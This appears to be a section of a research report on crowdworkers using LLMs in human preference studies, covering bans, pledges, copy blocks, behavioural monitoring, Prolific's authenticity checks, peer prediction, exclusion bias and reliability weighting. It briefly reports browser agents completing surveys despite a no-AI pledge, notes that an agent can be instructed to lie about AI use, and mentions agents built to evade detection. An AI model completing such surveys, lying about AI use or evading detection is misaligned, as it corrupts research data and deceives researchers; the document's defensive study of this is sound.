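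Even if using an LLM makes participants' answers more accurate, it is still a problem for studies of what people prefer, how their opinions vary or what they can do alone. A model might predict the average vote well but miss that older participants disagree with younger ones. If a participant dislikes a reply that an LLM rates as excellent, replacing the participant's verdict with the LLM's removes the information that the researcher paid for.

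Even in these studies, the kind of help participants get from an LLM matters. Zulkey reports that Janet Xu, one of the researchers behind the Prolific survey, distinguishes between using an LLM to express an opinion and repeating the LLM's account of what other people think. If a participant reads two replies, chooses one and then asks ChatGPT to tidy up the written explanation, the vote is still valid.

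## Preventing and detecting language-model use

Researchers who need people's own judgments can discourage LLM use or try to detect it afterwards. The measures range in effort from adding a sentence to the instructions to having a supervisor watch participants work.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowds, 44 had noticed LLM use. Of those 44, 41 had expected it and 31 had taken precautions. Twenty-one had warned participants, 19 had added attention checks, ten had disabled copying and pasting, and six had used CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out bots). LLMs pass nearly all attention checks. Of the ten who expected LLM use but took no precautions, five had not known what to do.

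### A rule against LLM use

The main evidence on warnings comes from *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky et al., 2025), whose studies ran on Prolific in July 2023. In the first study, 161 participants summarised a medical abstract with no instructions about LLMs. A classifier trained on human and ChatGPT summaries estimated LLM use at 33–35%, depending on the counting method.

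The second study randomly divided 720 participants among nine versions of the same task. Participants saw either no instruction about AI, a mild request to use their own words, or a warning that they must not use ChatGPT or other AI models and that the researchers would be monitoring them. The abstract appeared as ordinary text, as an image, or on a page that blocked copying and pasting. The table gives the classifier's estimates of LLM use.

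| Instruction | Ordinary text | Text as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Use your own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| AI forbidden, with monitoring | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Forbidding AI and either showing the text as an image or disabling copying cut estimated use from 27.6% to about 16%. Averaged across the table, the ban lowered use by about six percentage points, the image by nearly eight and disabled copying by seven. The mild request not to use AI lowered it by only two points, which could be chance. Some of the remaining 16% may be classifier error, because in the first study the classifier flagged 9% of summaries from people who had not pasted anything.

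The ban also led participants to keep fewer of the abstract's important keywords, perhaps because they avoided reusing its phrases. It may also have made them less willing to admit LLM use. With ordinary text, the share who admitted it fell from 15.8% without instructions to 3.0% under the ban, far more than the classifier's estimate did.

Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* cites this experiment as evidence that "explicit, reasoned instructions" reduce AI use from 10.9% to 7.1%. But the instruction behind the 7.1% figure banned AI use and warned of monitoring without giving a reason. Both figures come from a much stricter count, which included only summaries that participants finished implausibly fast or pasted with a trace of ChatGPT's interface. On that count, AI use was lower with the mild request (4.4%) than with the ban. With about 80 people in each group,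 these differences amount to a few people.

Giving participants a reason not to use LLMs is still sensible because it adds only one sentence to the instructions. According to Stanford GSB, people in the 2024 Prolific survey who never used LLMs on studies tended to cite concerns about authenticity and validity, so some participants already care about the reason. A preference study could tell participants: "Please choose the reply you prefer without asking an AI tool. We want to know what people prefer, and a chatbot can't tell us that." Researchers should also specify whether participants may use a search engine to check facts, since a careful participant might otherwise skip a check the researchers wanted.

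### Asking for a pledge

A pledge takes participants a few more seconds. Xu and Malkin tested one in the 2025 experiments where they also compared Prolific and MTurk. Each of the 250 participants was given one of five versions of the study and answered questions about drones and privacy, some of them open-ended.

| Platform and version | Participants | Suspected LLM use |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific, five minutes | 50 | 8% |
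| Prolific, ten minutes | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific, five minutes with a pledge | 50 | 0% |
| MTurk, five minutes | 49 | 84% |
| MTurk, five minutes, copying and pasting disabled | 51 | At least 27.5%, by different criteria |

On a separate page at the start, the researchers explained that they needed the "real opinions of real people" and asked participants to pledge to finish without AI. Suspected use fell from four people in 50 to none with the pledge. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 12% of the time, before correcting for the study's multiple comparisons. The result is encouraging, but it is also compatible with a true rate of 5% with the pledge.

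The pledge also deterred some autonomous agents. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin gave browser agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity three versions of the survey, and each agent attempted each version 30 times. Adding the pledge reduced Claude's completed attempts from 17 to none and Perplexity's from 21 to seven. In all seven, Perplexity selected the option saying that it could not guarantee to avoid AI. Google's Gemini refused every version. The survey ended with a question about AI use, and agents reported some in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed. The question is an easy way to filter out unsophisticated users of commercial agents, but someone who builds an agent to earn money can instruct it to lie.

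### Tasks that are no faster with an LLM

Participants have less reason to open a chatbot if it won't save them time. In Veselovsky and colleagues' second study, participants who admitted using an LLM spent 21.9% less time on the task. When the page used an image or blocked copying, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Prolific suggests asking participants about recent personal experience, such as what they were looking for when they last opened a social media app, instead of their general view of social media. It also suggests questions that refer back to material in the study. An LLM can invent an experience, but participants first have to explain the context to the LLM, which for a short answer may take longer than writing the answer themselves.

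Images are a weaker obstacle than they were in July 2023, because ChatGPT became able to read them that September and a participant can now give it a screenshot. Video and interactive tasks may remain obstacles for longer. *Initial Attempts to Detect or Screen Out AI Responses Prove Elusive*, an account of one research lab's efforts, lists video tasks and online games among the activities that ChatGPT's agent does differently from people. Adding a game to a preference study can help identify agents, but it won't stop a person from asking ChatGPT which output to choose.

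Preference studies with long replies are vulnerable to language-model use because reading the replies takes minutes, while pasting them into a chatbot and asking for a verdict takes well under a minute. Shortening the replies or highlighting the differences between them reduces the temptation. Researchers can also let participants ask the models about something they care about, as the Prolific study of 28 models did. Participants then have their own reasons for reading the answers, and a chatbot has no information about what they hoped to learn.

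### Disabling copying and pasting

A few lines of code can stop participants from copying a question or pasting an answer. This reduced estimated LLM use in the 2023 experiment, but in Xu and Malkin's trial on MTurk, 29.4% of the 51 participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question or "traffic jam" to one about data policies. In addition, 13.7% of responses arrived without typing records, which suggests that some people had altered or switched off the page's code.

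The fall in suspected LLM use on MTurk, from 84% to at least 27.5%, does not measure how well the block worked, because the block also removed Xu and Malkin's main evidence of LLM use, which was copying and pasting. They had to judge the responses collected under the block by other signs. They recommend leaving copying enabled, although they think a block might work better on other platforms.

Blocking copy and paste also inconveniences honest participants, including those who paste text into a translator or write long answers in another program. In a study that collects only votes, participants have nothing to paste back, so the block can only stop them from copying the replies out, and they can get around that with a screenshot. For most preference studies, it seems better to leave copying enabled and record it.

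### Records of typing and window switching

A survey page can record when participants type, copy, paste, move the mouse or leave the window. An earlier version of *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla et al., 2025) recommends recording the time between key presses, how long participants hold each key and how often they use backspace. Very even typing or a cursor that moves in straight lines may indicate a machine, although newer agents have begun to vary their movements.

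Copying and pasting are more useful signs of LLM use than speed. Xu and Malkin flagged anyone who copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from outside, or who pasted something for every open-ended question. They did not count a single copy or paste as suspicious, because 31% of participants did one. These criteria miss people who retype an LLM's answer and wrongly flag people who copy a term to look it up and then paste in their own draft.

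Window switching by itself was a poor indicator of LLM use. Classifying people as LLM users if they left the page at least once per open-ended question matched Xu and Malkin's main criteria for 79.9% of participants. Those criteria flagged only 46 of the 199 participants, so assuming that nobody used an LLM would have matched them for 76.9%.

LLM users may even take longer than other participants. In the drone survey, suspected LLM users took a median of 607 seconds and everyone else took 372, though the difference was not statistically significant. Yet of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed LLM use, 28 cited unusually fast completion as a sign. Just as many cited an AI-like writing style, and only five had used automatic detectors. Velutharambath and colleagues consider the available detectors too unreliable to settle individual cases.

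Some of the telltale answers in the drone survey are also weaker evidence of LLM use than they seem. When asked whom they would invite to dinner, 16 of the 46 suspected LLM users named a scientist, compared with one of the other 153 participants. But 41 of the 46 suspected users were on MTurk and 145 of the other 153 participants were on Prolific, so comparing the two groups is almost the same as comparing the two platforms.

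Patterns across a whole questionnaire can help somewhat in detecting agents. Wang and colleagues found text detectors nearly useless against agents and built a detector that uses four such patterns. Their simulated agents answered more optional questions than people did, wrote answers of more uniform length, rarely gave very short ones and stayed slightly closer to the wording of the question. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of people, the detector caught 27.7% of agent-completed surveys, compared with 12.0% for the best existing detectors. In a sample of 1,000 with 100 agents, it would flag about 28 agents and 45 people. It needs several written answers from each participant and a few responses that researchers know to be human.

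### What these methods miss in a vote

Text-based methods cannot detect AI use in preference judgments, because a click contains no text. If a participant pastes two replies into ChatGPT, reads "I would choose B" and clicks B, the vote is identical to one from somebody who read both replies. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, advise judging a detector by the share of AI text it misses and the share of human text it wrongly flags, but for bounded responses such as clicks, a text detector misses all AI use.

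Requiring participants to explain their votes in writing gives researchers text to check for LLM use, but it may also encourage that use. A participant who would have voted without help may open ChatGPT to write the explanation, and can then easily ask it about the vote as well. An LLM-written explanation could also accompany a sincere vote, for example when a participant only wants help with grammar.

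Records of participants' behaviour can still help detect language-model use. If someone copies both replies, leaves the page for 20 seconds and then votes, a plausible explanation is that they asked a language model to choose, though they may have been translating the replies. These records would not show that someone had photographed the screen with a phone.

### Prolific's authenticity checks

Researchers who don't want to build their own monitoring can use a platform's. Prolific's *What are authenticity checks?* describes the platform's two free checks. The LLM check looks for behaviour such as pasting and switching tabs, but only on free-text questions. It works best with one question per page, and Prolific advises against using it for very short answers. The bot check looks for signs of automation on every type of question. In a study that collects only votes, the bot check might therefore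 catch an agent, but neither check is designed to catch a person who asks ChatGPT which reply is better.

According to Prolific, 98.7% of the LLM check's flags in testing were correct (its precision), and the check wrongly flagged 0.6% of genuine responses. As with attention checks, precision depends on how common assisted responses are. If the check catches 80% of them, about 93% of its flags will be correct when 9% of responses are assisted, but only about 57% will be when 1% are.

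Prolific reports 100% accuracy for the bot check, based on its own trial with five agents. The trial also tested other methods, and all of its human participants had the highest approval ratings.

| Method | Agents caught | People wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific's bot check | 100% | 0% |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% |
| Google's reCAPTCHA score, through Qualtrics | 96% | 7% |
| Three visual puzzles | 100% | 29% |
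| Attention checks | 32% | 14% |
| Consistency checks | 30% | 15% |

If ten of 1,000 submissions came from agents, mouse tracking would flag about nine agents and 40 people. The visual puzzles would flag all ten agents and about 287 people. Prolific also warns that mouse-tracking thresholds need adjusting for each survey, so a researcher who copied the test's settings could get less accurate results.

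Prolific designed the trial, and its engineers built one of the five agents to avoid detection. The company keeps some of its checks and thresholds secret so that cheaters can't work around them. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means customers have to take the accuracy figure on trust, which is the basis of Westwood's objection. A fair compromise would be to let independent researchers test the check with their own agents and participants, without seeing its code.

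Prolific backs its bot check with a refund, but pays only for submissions that the check itself flags as "low authenticity". *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* advertises "twice your money back for any AI agent our powerful study checks miss". Under its conditions, however, a researcher receives nothing for an agent that gets past the bot check, even with good evidence from another source. The guarantee therefore covers agents that got through Prolific's vetting of participants and were then caught during the study.

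Prolific's guarantee gives researchers a refund in Prolific credits, worth double the participant's pay and the platform's fee. Researchers can claim it even if they reject the submission. It doesn't cover "mixed" results or anything the LLM check finds, and researchers in Italy, Spain and Brazil can't claim it. Few refunds could mean that there are few agents or that the check misses them, so the guarantee is not independent evidence that participants are human.

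### Verified identity and supervised sessions

*How Prolific detects bots and AI in online research* (Denison, 2025) describes live identity checks as one of the ways Prolific keeps out bots. These checks make it harder for one person to run many accounts, and so make a large fleet of agents more expensive, but a verified person can still open ChatGPT in another window. Honest participants also have to hand over identity documents, which some will refuse to do. It makes more sense for a platform to collect these documents once than for every research team to ask for them.

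Only supervision lets researchers see how a participant reaches a vote. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest laboratory studies or supervised online sessions when human authorship is crucial and other measures aren't enough. One researcher in their survey preferred a small in-house group of annotators and random checks of their work. Xu and Malkin propose screen recordings as a last resort and suggest that platforms offer the locked-down browsers that some universities use for exams, but they tested neither. A locked-down browser doesn't prevent someone from using a phone, and a screen recording may capture private messages.

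Supervising every session is expensive. For 400 15-minute sessions, a supervisor who can watch five people at once would need 20 hours. It is probably better to supervise a random subset of participants and compare their votes with the rest. If the win rates agree, there is less reason to worry about the unsupervised votes. If they differ, unsupervised participants may be delegating the task to a language model, but people may also vote more carefully or more politely when someone is watching.

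### Using other participants' answers

Peer prediction is a way of scoring answers without knowing the correct ones. In its simplest form, it rewards participants whose answers help to predict other participants' answers. LLM use defeats this because when two people copy the same model, their answers predict each other very well. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang et al., 2025) proposes giving participants credit only for information that a model's answers don't already provide.

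For a study in which several people vote on the same pairs of replies, the method works as follows:

1. The researcher asks an LLM to vote on the pairs too.
2. The researcher sorts the pairs by the LLM's vote, putting those where it chose A in one group and those where it chose B in another.
3. Within a group, the researcher calculates how often a participant agrees with another participant about the same pair.
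4. The researcher subtracts how often the participant's vote on one pair matches the other person's vote on a different pair in the group.
5. The participant's score is the average of this difference over both groups.

The subtraction removes agreement that occurs only because both people usually choose A. Suppose that, among pairs where the LLM chose A, careful participants choose A 70% of the time, and two of them agree on a given pair 70% of the time.

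| Participant | Agrees about the same pair | Matches on a different pair | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes carefully | 70% | 58% | 12 points |
| Copies the LLM | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |

A simple agreement rate would rate the copier as highly as the careful participant. The copier scores zero here because voting A on every pair in the group gives no clue about which of them other people see differently. (With more than two answer options, the method counts two answers as agreeing if they occur together more often than chance would predict.)

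The method's guarantees depend on several assumptions. It can deter every kind of cheating only if the researcher's LLM answers account for nearly all of the connection between a cheater's LLM answers and everyone else's. Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption with five models and found that it generally failed. Even two sets of answers from the same model remained related after the team accounted for a third set.

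A weaker assumption is enough if participants cheat simply, by answering some questions honestly and copying or guessing the rest. After accounting for the researcher's LLM answers, two people's answers must still be more closely related to each other than an LLM's are to a person's or to another LLM's. This assumption generally held when the researcher used the same model as the cheaters, but could fail with a different one. If researchers don't know which model participants use, they can calculate a score with each likely model and use the lowest.

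It seems quite likely that some participants in a preference study will read both replies and use ChatGPT to decide close calls. This is similar to the more complicated cheating that Zhang and colleagues regard as unrealistic, in which someone works out an answer and then blends it with the LLM's.

The method also treats participants as interchangeable. Someone with unusual but sincere tastes may score poorly because their votes don't predict anyone else's, and dropping low scorers could remove a minority's preferences. Sincere voters also score near zero on pairs where everybody agrees with the LLM, because their votes add no information beyond the LLM's.

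In the main test on preference judgments, Zhang and colleagues used the same 10,461 comparisons that Jha later analysed. They replaced up to 20% of the participants with simulated ones who copied GPT-4, and added others who guessed or mostly gave the most common answer. Given one simulated cheater and one original participant, the new method gave the cheater the lower score 85% of the time on average, compared with 65–70% for the four alternatives. In the worst tenth of trials, the rate was 77% or below for the new method and 45% or below for the alternatives, which is worse than chance.

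The simulated copiers, however, delegated every vote, whereas the ChatGPT histories suggest that real participants usually ask about only a few questions. Participants who do that would score much closer to honest ones. Older methods also did well when few people copied an LLM, which is probably the usual situation on Prolific. The newer method needs several people to judge the same pairs and cast many votes each, so it can't score votes on Arena, where participants write their own prompts. It seems most useful to a company with a regular pool of annotators, for deciding whose work to look at more closely.

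### Consent, accessibility and pay

Monitoring software can collect far more than researchers need. A record of every key press includes sentences that a participant deleted, and a record of pasted text may include private text pasted by accident. Xu and Malkin told participants in the consent form that they would record IP addresses, typing, clicks and mouse movements. Other researchers should be equally explicit, and can often record less. For a preference study, it is enough to record that a participant copied both replies and left the page for 20 seconds. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* warns that checks based on IP addresses need careful evaluation under EU data-protection rules.

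Several of these safeguards also flag or hinder people who need help with reading or writing. Dictation software can enter a paragraph without normal typing, and someone using a translator may copy both replies and switch windows repeatedly. Screen readers can't read text inside an image unless the researcher supplies a description, which an LLM could read too. Hidden instructions meant only for an LLM, such as white text on a white background, can confuse people who use assistive technology or dark mode. Prolific advises against the bot check in studies that require accessibility tools, but participants may use such tools in any study, often without the researcher knowing.

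A simple remedy is to allow translation and dictation in the rule and ask participants before the task whether they will use either. If they say yes, researchers should give little weight to pasting and window switching, but should still apply other checks, because anyone could claim the exemption. Translation tools can be LLMs, so the rule should distinguish between translating a reply and asking an LLM which reply is better.

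False accusations have consequences beyond one study. The participant version of Prolific's *What are authenticity checks?* explains that a flag triggers a warning and that repeated flags may lead to a temporary ban, which the support team can't lift or shorten. At the claimed error rate of 0.6%, an honest person who completed 500 studies with the check would expect about three false flags. A rejection also lowers the person's approval rating. Someone with 49 approvals and one rejection has a 98% rating, too low for a study that requires more than 98%.

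Researchers differ in how they respond to suspected LLM use. Of the 44 respondents to Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed LLM use, 17 had rejected submissions, 7 had withheld payment and 13 had taken no action. In an older help page, *What is an authenticity check?*, Prolific told researchers that they could reject clearly inauthentic submissions and should ask the company to review uncertain cases. Its newer advice on preventing AI use adds that researchers' own safeguards, such as question design or a custom check, are not in themselves grounds for rejection.

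Researchers should not withhold pay because of a detector's flag alone. They can pay the participant and decide separately whether to use the data. Clients usually pay anyway, since the histories showed them paying even for prohibited ChatGPT use. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including those they suspected, and told participants that admitting LLM use would not affect their pay. In their five-minute Prolific survey, paying the four people they suspected cost $5.

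## Excluding data and analysing what remains

Researchers who pay everyone still have to decide whose answers to use. Excluding participants who seem careless can make a result more accurate, but it can also create a difference that wasn't there or remove people who answered honestly and disagreed with the rest.

### Exclusion rules written before the results

Researchers should write their exclusion rules before they see which model is winning, because even a reasonable rule can change the conclusion by chance. Suppose a study collects 1,000 votes and 530 favour model A, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). The researcher then drops 60 votes that took under eight seconds. Of these, 27 were for A and 33 for B, a split that could easily arise by chance. The remaining votes favour A by 503 to 437, which is significant (p = 0.03). If the hurried votes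 had favoured A, the researcher might have chosen a cutoff of five seconds, or none, without intending to cheat.

The danger of excluding data is greatest at the top of a leaderboard. In the Arena data that Huang and colleagues analysed, removing two votes was enough to change the first-placed model, and removing three changed which models were in the top five. A small adjustment to a minimum response time could easily remove that many votes.

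The written rule should state which checks count, how many failures lead to exclusion, the minimum response time, and whether a failure removes one vote or all of that person's votes. It should also specify how to treat ties, since Arena's developers have described both counting a tie as half a win and dropping it. If an unforeseen problem arises, someone who sees only the response times and check results, not the votes, can still revise the rule safely.

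### Checks before and after assignment

In many AI evaluations, researchers randomly assign participants to conditions, or arms. Suppose half the participants take a test with an AI assistant and half take it alone. In both arms, 70% of people are diligent and score 70%, and the other 30% are hasty and score 50%. The assistant doesn't change anyone's score, so both arms average 64%.

After the test, the researchers ask the people in the AI arm what the assistant advised, and exclude those who don't know. This removes all the hasty people from that arm. The people who worked alone received no advice, so they aren't asked the question and none of them are excluded.

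| | Worked alone | Had the AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Diligent people (70% of each arm) | 70% | 70% |
| Hasty people (30% of each arm) | 50% | 50% |
| Everyone | 64% | 64% |
| Those left after the check | 64% | 70% |

The assistant now appears to raise scores by six points. If the researchers had instead given all participants the same attention check before assigning them to arms, both arms would have scored 70%.

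Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) argue in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* that excluding these subjects can bias an experiment's results. Random assignment makes the arms alike on average, so a difference in their results must come from the treatment or from chance. But if the treatment affects who passes a later check, the people left in each arm are no longer comparable, and the resulting bias can go in either direction. A check before assignment avoids this because the treatment can't affect its result, although the findings then apply only to people attentive enough to pass.

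Excluding people who fail a later check can bias the results even when failure rates are equal. In an example adapted from their proof, people read either a plain or a technical explanation by a chatbot and say whether they trust it, and the wording has no effect on trust.

| A third of participants each | Trust the chatbot | Check after plain version | Check after technical version |
|---|---|---|---|
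| Novices | Yes | Pass | Fail, because it confuses them |
| Experts | No | Fail, because they skim it | Pass |
| Everyone else | No | Pass | Pass |

Excluding participants who fail the check creates a false difference between the arms, even though a third fail in each. Half of those who pass after the plain version trust the chatbot, compared with none of those who pass after the technical version. Among all participants, a third trust the chatbot in both arms.

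Aronow and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data when they repeated an experiment on public support for nuclear strikes. The 2,733 MTurk participants read that, against a terrorist laboratory, nuclear weapons would be as effective as conventional ones, somewhat more effective or much more effective. They later answered a question that checked whether they had understood the comparison. The failure rates in the first and last conditions were nearly the same, at 6.4% and 7.5%, but women made up 24.9% of those who failed in the first and 63.7% of those who failed in the last.

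The original experiment excluded people who failed this check. Keeping them strengthened its main conclusion, that Americans will support a nuclear strike if it is more effective. Some of the people excluded as inattentive had read the article but thought that a drop in effectiveness the researchers called "moderate" was large.

The practice is common even among specialists. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) reviewed 75 experimental studies published in three leading political science journals between 2012 and 2014. About one in four dropped participants or analysed a subset based on something that happened after assignment. Others adjusted for such a variable statistically, which can cause the same bias.

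The safe analysis compares the arms using everyone assigned to them, including people who failed a later check. Its drawback is that careless participants dilute the effect. If the assistant raised scores by ten points for the 70% of participants who were careful and did nothing for the rest, the comparison would show a seven-point gain. That correctly estimates the assistant's average effect on this mix of participants, but it underestimates the effect on careful ones.

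Aronow and colleagues also show how to calculate limits on the effect among people who would pass the check in either arm, but the limits are often too wide to be useful. Suppose each arm in the assistant example has 1,000 people, and each person answers one question. In the arm that worked alone, 640 people answered correctly. About 300 of the 1,000 would have failed the check in the other arm, but nobody knows which 300. If all of them were right, the remaining 700 scored 340/700, or 49%. If all of them were wrong, the remaining 700 scored 640/700, or 91%. The people who passed in the AI arm scored 70%, so the assistant's effect could be anywhere from a 21-point drop to a 21-point gain.

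Preference studies are less exposed because each participant sees both models, but a model can still influence who stays in the study. Petrova and colleagues used an LLM to monitor conversations for signs of low effort, such as one-word messages, and removed participants after three warnings. Participants received these warnings while talking to their two assigned models, so if one model gave dull answers, the people it bored would be more likely to be removed before they could vote against it. The rule removed less than 1.6% of the sample, so it can't have had much effect on the overall results, but a stricter rule might.

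Researchers should therefore do most of their screening before the first comparison. Later checks are still useful for estimating how much contamination remains.

### Low agreement and honest dissent

Careful people can disagree about almost everything, so excluding participants who often disagree with others can remove careful ones. The practice is tempting in preference studies because there are no wrong votes to screen for. Zhao and colleagues asked four students to rate models' answers. The students were enthusiastic about language technology and could ask the researchers for clarification, yet they agreed little more than chance would predict. The table breaks down their agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect).

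| Models compared | Thesis | Organisation | Reasoning | Perspectives | Writing style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | 0.11 | 0.07 | −0.12 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.05 |

The average agreement is 0.06. A researcher who required agreement of even 0.3 would have rejected all 20 sets of ratings. The study shows that low agreement isn't proof of low effort, but four students are too few to estimate how much people disagree in general, and the questions were chosen for being open-ended.

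Some disagreement between participants is linked to the groups they belong to. In the Prolific study of 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Participants over 55 also voted for ties more often than those under 35 (12.5% compared with 9.7%), so a filter that penalised ties would remove more of the older participants.

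Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, divided LMArena votes by the language of the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best single choice overall but did much worse in some languages. When they instead maximised performance in the worst-served language, the best choice was a mixture of four models. In the YouGov survey of 15,000 people commissioned by Zhang and colleagues, participants in all five countries differed widely in the values they wanted a chatbot's reply to express. English replies from 21 LLMs matched the preferences of only 41% of people. Agreement with an LLM would therefore be a particularly bad test of a participant's honesty.

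Excluding participants who often disagree with others can hide real differences in preference. Suppose 80% of participants choose model A in 70% of their votes, the other 20% choose it in 20% of theirs, and everyone votes sincerely. A's win rate is then 60%. A member of the majority agrees with a random other participant 54% of the time, and a member of the minority does so 44% of the time. If each person has voted often enough for these rates to separate the two groups, dropping the fifth of participants with the lowest agreement removes the whole minority and raises A's win rate to 70%.

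A better test is whether participants agree with themselves. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, a 2025 paper on predicting how different groups rate text, suggests checking self-consistency to tell whether a disagreement is substantive. A participant who still prefers B when the pair is shown again with the sides swapped probably has a real preference for it. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing each participant's overall ranking of the models with other people's, since people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about models. This comparison would work better for subjective questions, but it would still flag the minority in the example.

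Raters can also disagree because they use the rating scale differently. If one person scores three replies 5, 4 and 3 and another scores them 3, 2 and 1, they never agree on a score but rank the replies identically. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) found that consistent harshness or leniency caused much of the disagreement in some of its data. Differences between the conversations became visible only after the analysis adjusted for each rater's severity. In cases like this, adjusting for severity is better than excluding harsh or lenient raters.

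### Estimating each participant's reliability

Instead of keeping or dropping people, researchers can give more weight to those who seem reliable. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the standard method for this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They designed it for medical records, where observers may record different things about the same patient and nobody knows the truth. The method estimates the true answers and each observer's error rates together.

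Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal each label 100 chatbot replies as harmful or harmless. All three agree on 34 replies. Ana disagrees with the other two on 18, Ben on 24 and Cal on 24. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that half the replies are harmful and that each person is equally accurate on both kinds. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Take the majority's label as the truth for now. Ana matches it on 82 replies, and Ben and Cal on 76 each, so their estimated accuracies are 82%, 76% and 76%.
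2. Use those accuracies to calculate how likely each label is to be true. When Ana disagrees with the other two, she has a 31% chance of being right.
3. Recalculate everyone's accuracy, counting each label in proportion to its probability. Ana's falls to 78%, and Ben's and Cal's fall to 70%.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The estimates slowly converge to 90% for Ana and 60% each for Ben and Cal. With those accuracies, Ana has an 80% chance of being right when she disagrees with both of the others, so the algorithm chooses her answer over the majority's on all 18 of those replies. The evidence that Ana is more accurate is that she agrees with each of the others on 58 replies, while they agree with each other on only 52, as two people who were often guessing would.

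The full method doesn't need the two simplifying assumptions. It estimates how common each true answer is and an error matrix for each participant. Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, the documentation for one software version, describes the matrix as a table of how likely the person is to give each response for each true answer. For someone who labels everything harmless, the matrix would show that they are right about every harmless reply and wrong about every harmful one.

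The method assumes that people make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that Ben and Cal both copy the same chatbot, which is right 60% of the time, while Ana is still right 90% of the time. Ben and Cal always agree, so they always form the majority, and Ana agrees with them on 58 of the 100 replies. The algorithm therefore starts by estimating their accuracy at 100% and Ana's at 58%, and these estimates never change. It adopts the chatbot's labels, including 40 wrong ones, and ranks Ana last even though she is the most accurate.

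Copying is the extreme case, but people who share a misconception or a preference for long answers can produce the same failure. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine LLM judges were all wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test. A few items with expert-verified answers would reveal the problem, because Ben and Cal would get 40% of them wrong.

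Preference judgments pose a deeper problem, because the method assumes there is one true answer. If 60% of people sincerely prefer A's reply, it counts the other 40% of judgments as errors.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, adapted the idea to rankings by adding a reliability score for each participant, θ, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(\text{participant } k \text{ picks A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta_k (s_A - s_B)}}$$

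If a participant with θ = 1 has a 75% chance of picking model A over model B, one with θ = 0 picks A half the time, like someone clicking at random, and has no influence on the scores. A participant with θ = −1 picks A only 25% of the time, and the statistical model counts that person's votes for B as evidence for A. Reversing the sign of every θ and every score would fit the votes equally well, so the analyst has to assume that most participants are responsible. Without a constraint enforcing that assumption, five runs from different starting points produced two opposite rankings.

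When Liu and colleagues corrupted some participants' votes by randomising them, reversing them or turning them into ties, nearly all of those participants got scores below zero. On the original Arena votes, the model's score for predicting votes rose only from 0.750 to 0.758, where 0.5 is guessing. Estimating θ also takes many votes per person, so the researchers kept only participants with at least 50. That reduced a dataset of 33,000 votes from about 13,000 network addresses to 4,321 votes from 42 participants.

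A low θ means someone disagrees with the overall ranking, but it doesn't show whether that person is careless, is malicious or has different tastes. Liu and colleagues propose warning or excluding low scorers and rewarding high ones, which would give participants an incentive to conform. It would be safer to use θ to choose whose work to inspect, and to compare the rankings with and without the weights.

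### Worst-case bounds

Researchers who can't tell which responses are bad can still calculate how many it would take to overturn the result. Manski and Horowitz (1995), in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, showed that contaminated data often put limits on an average even when they can't determine it exactly. For a win rate, the limits follow from rearranging the earlier mixture formula to give *p*, the win rate among valid responses, from the observed rate *q* and the rate *b* at which contaminated responses pick A:

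$$p = \frac{q - cb}{1-c}$$

The worst case for A is that every contaminated response picked A, so *b* = 1. A still leads among the valid responses if

$$\frac{q - c}{1 - c} > \frac{1}{2} \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad c < 2q - 1$$

If 56% of responses favour A, then A also leads among the valid responses as long as the contaminated share *c* is below 12%, however the contaminated responses were split. For example, if A gets 560 of 1,000 votes, and 120 votes are contaminated and all went to A, then A has 440 of the 880 valid votes, which is exactly half.

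| Contamination rate | Lowest possible true win rate | Highest possible true win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 53.7% | 58.9% |
| 10% | 51.1% | 62.2% |
| 12% | 50.0% | 63.6% |
| 20% | 45.0% | 70.0% |

These limits ignore sampling error. With 1,000 independent votes, the 95% confidence interval around 56% starts at about 52.9%, and a lead that small survives only if *c* is below about 6%. The 12% limit applies to the preferences of people who answered properly. If the claim is instead about what all 1,000 participants would have chosen had they all tried, 60 bad votes are enough to erase the lead, because each could have been a vote for B.

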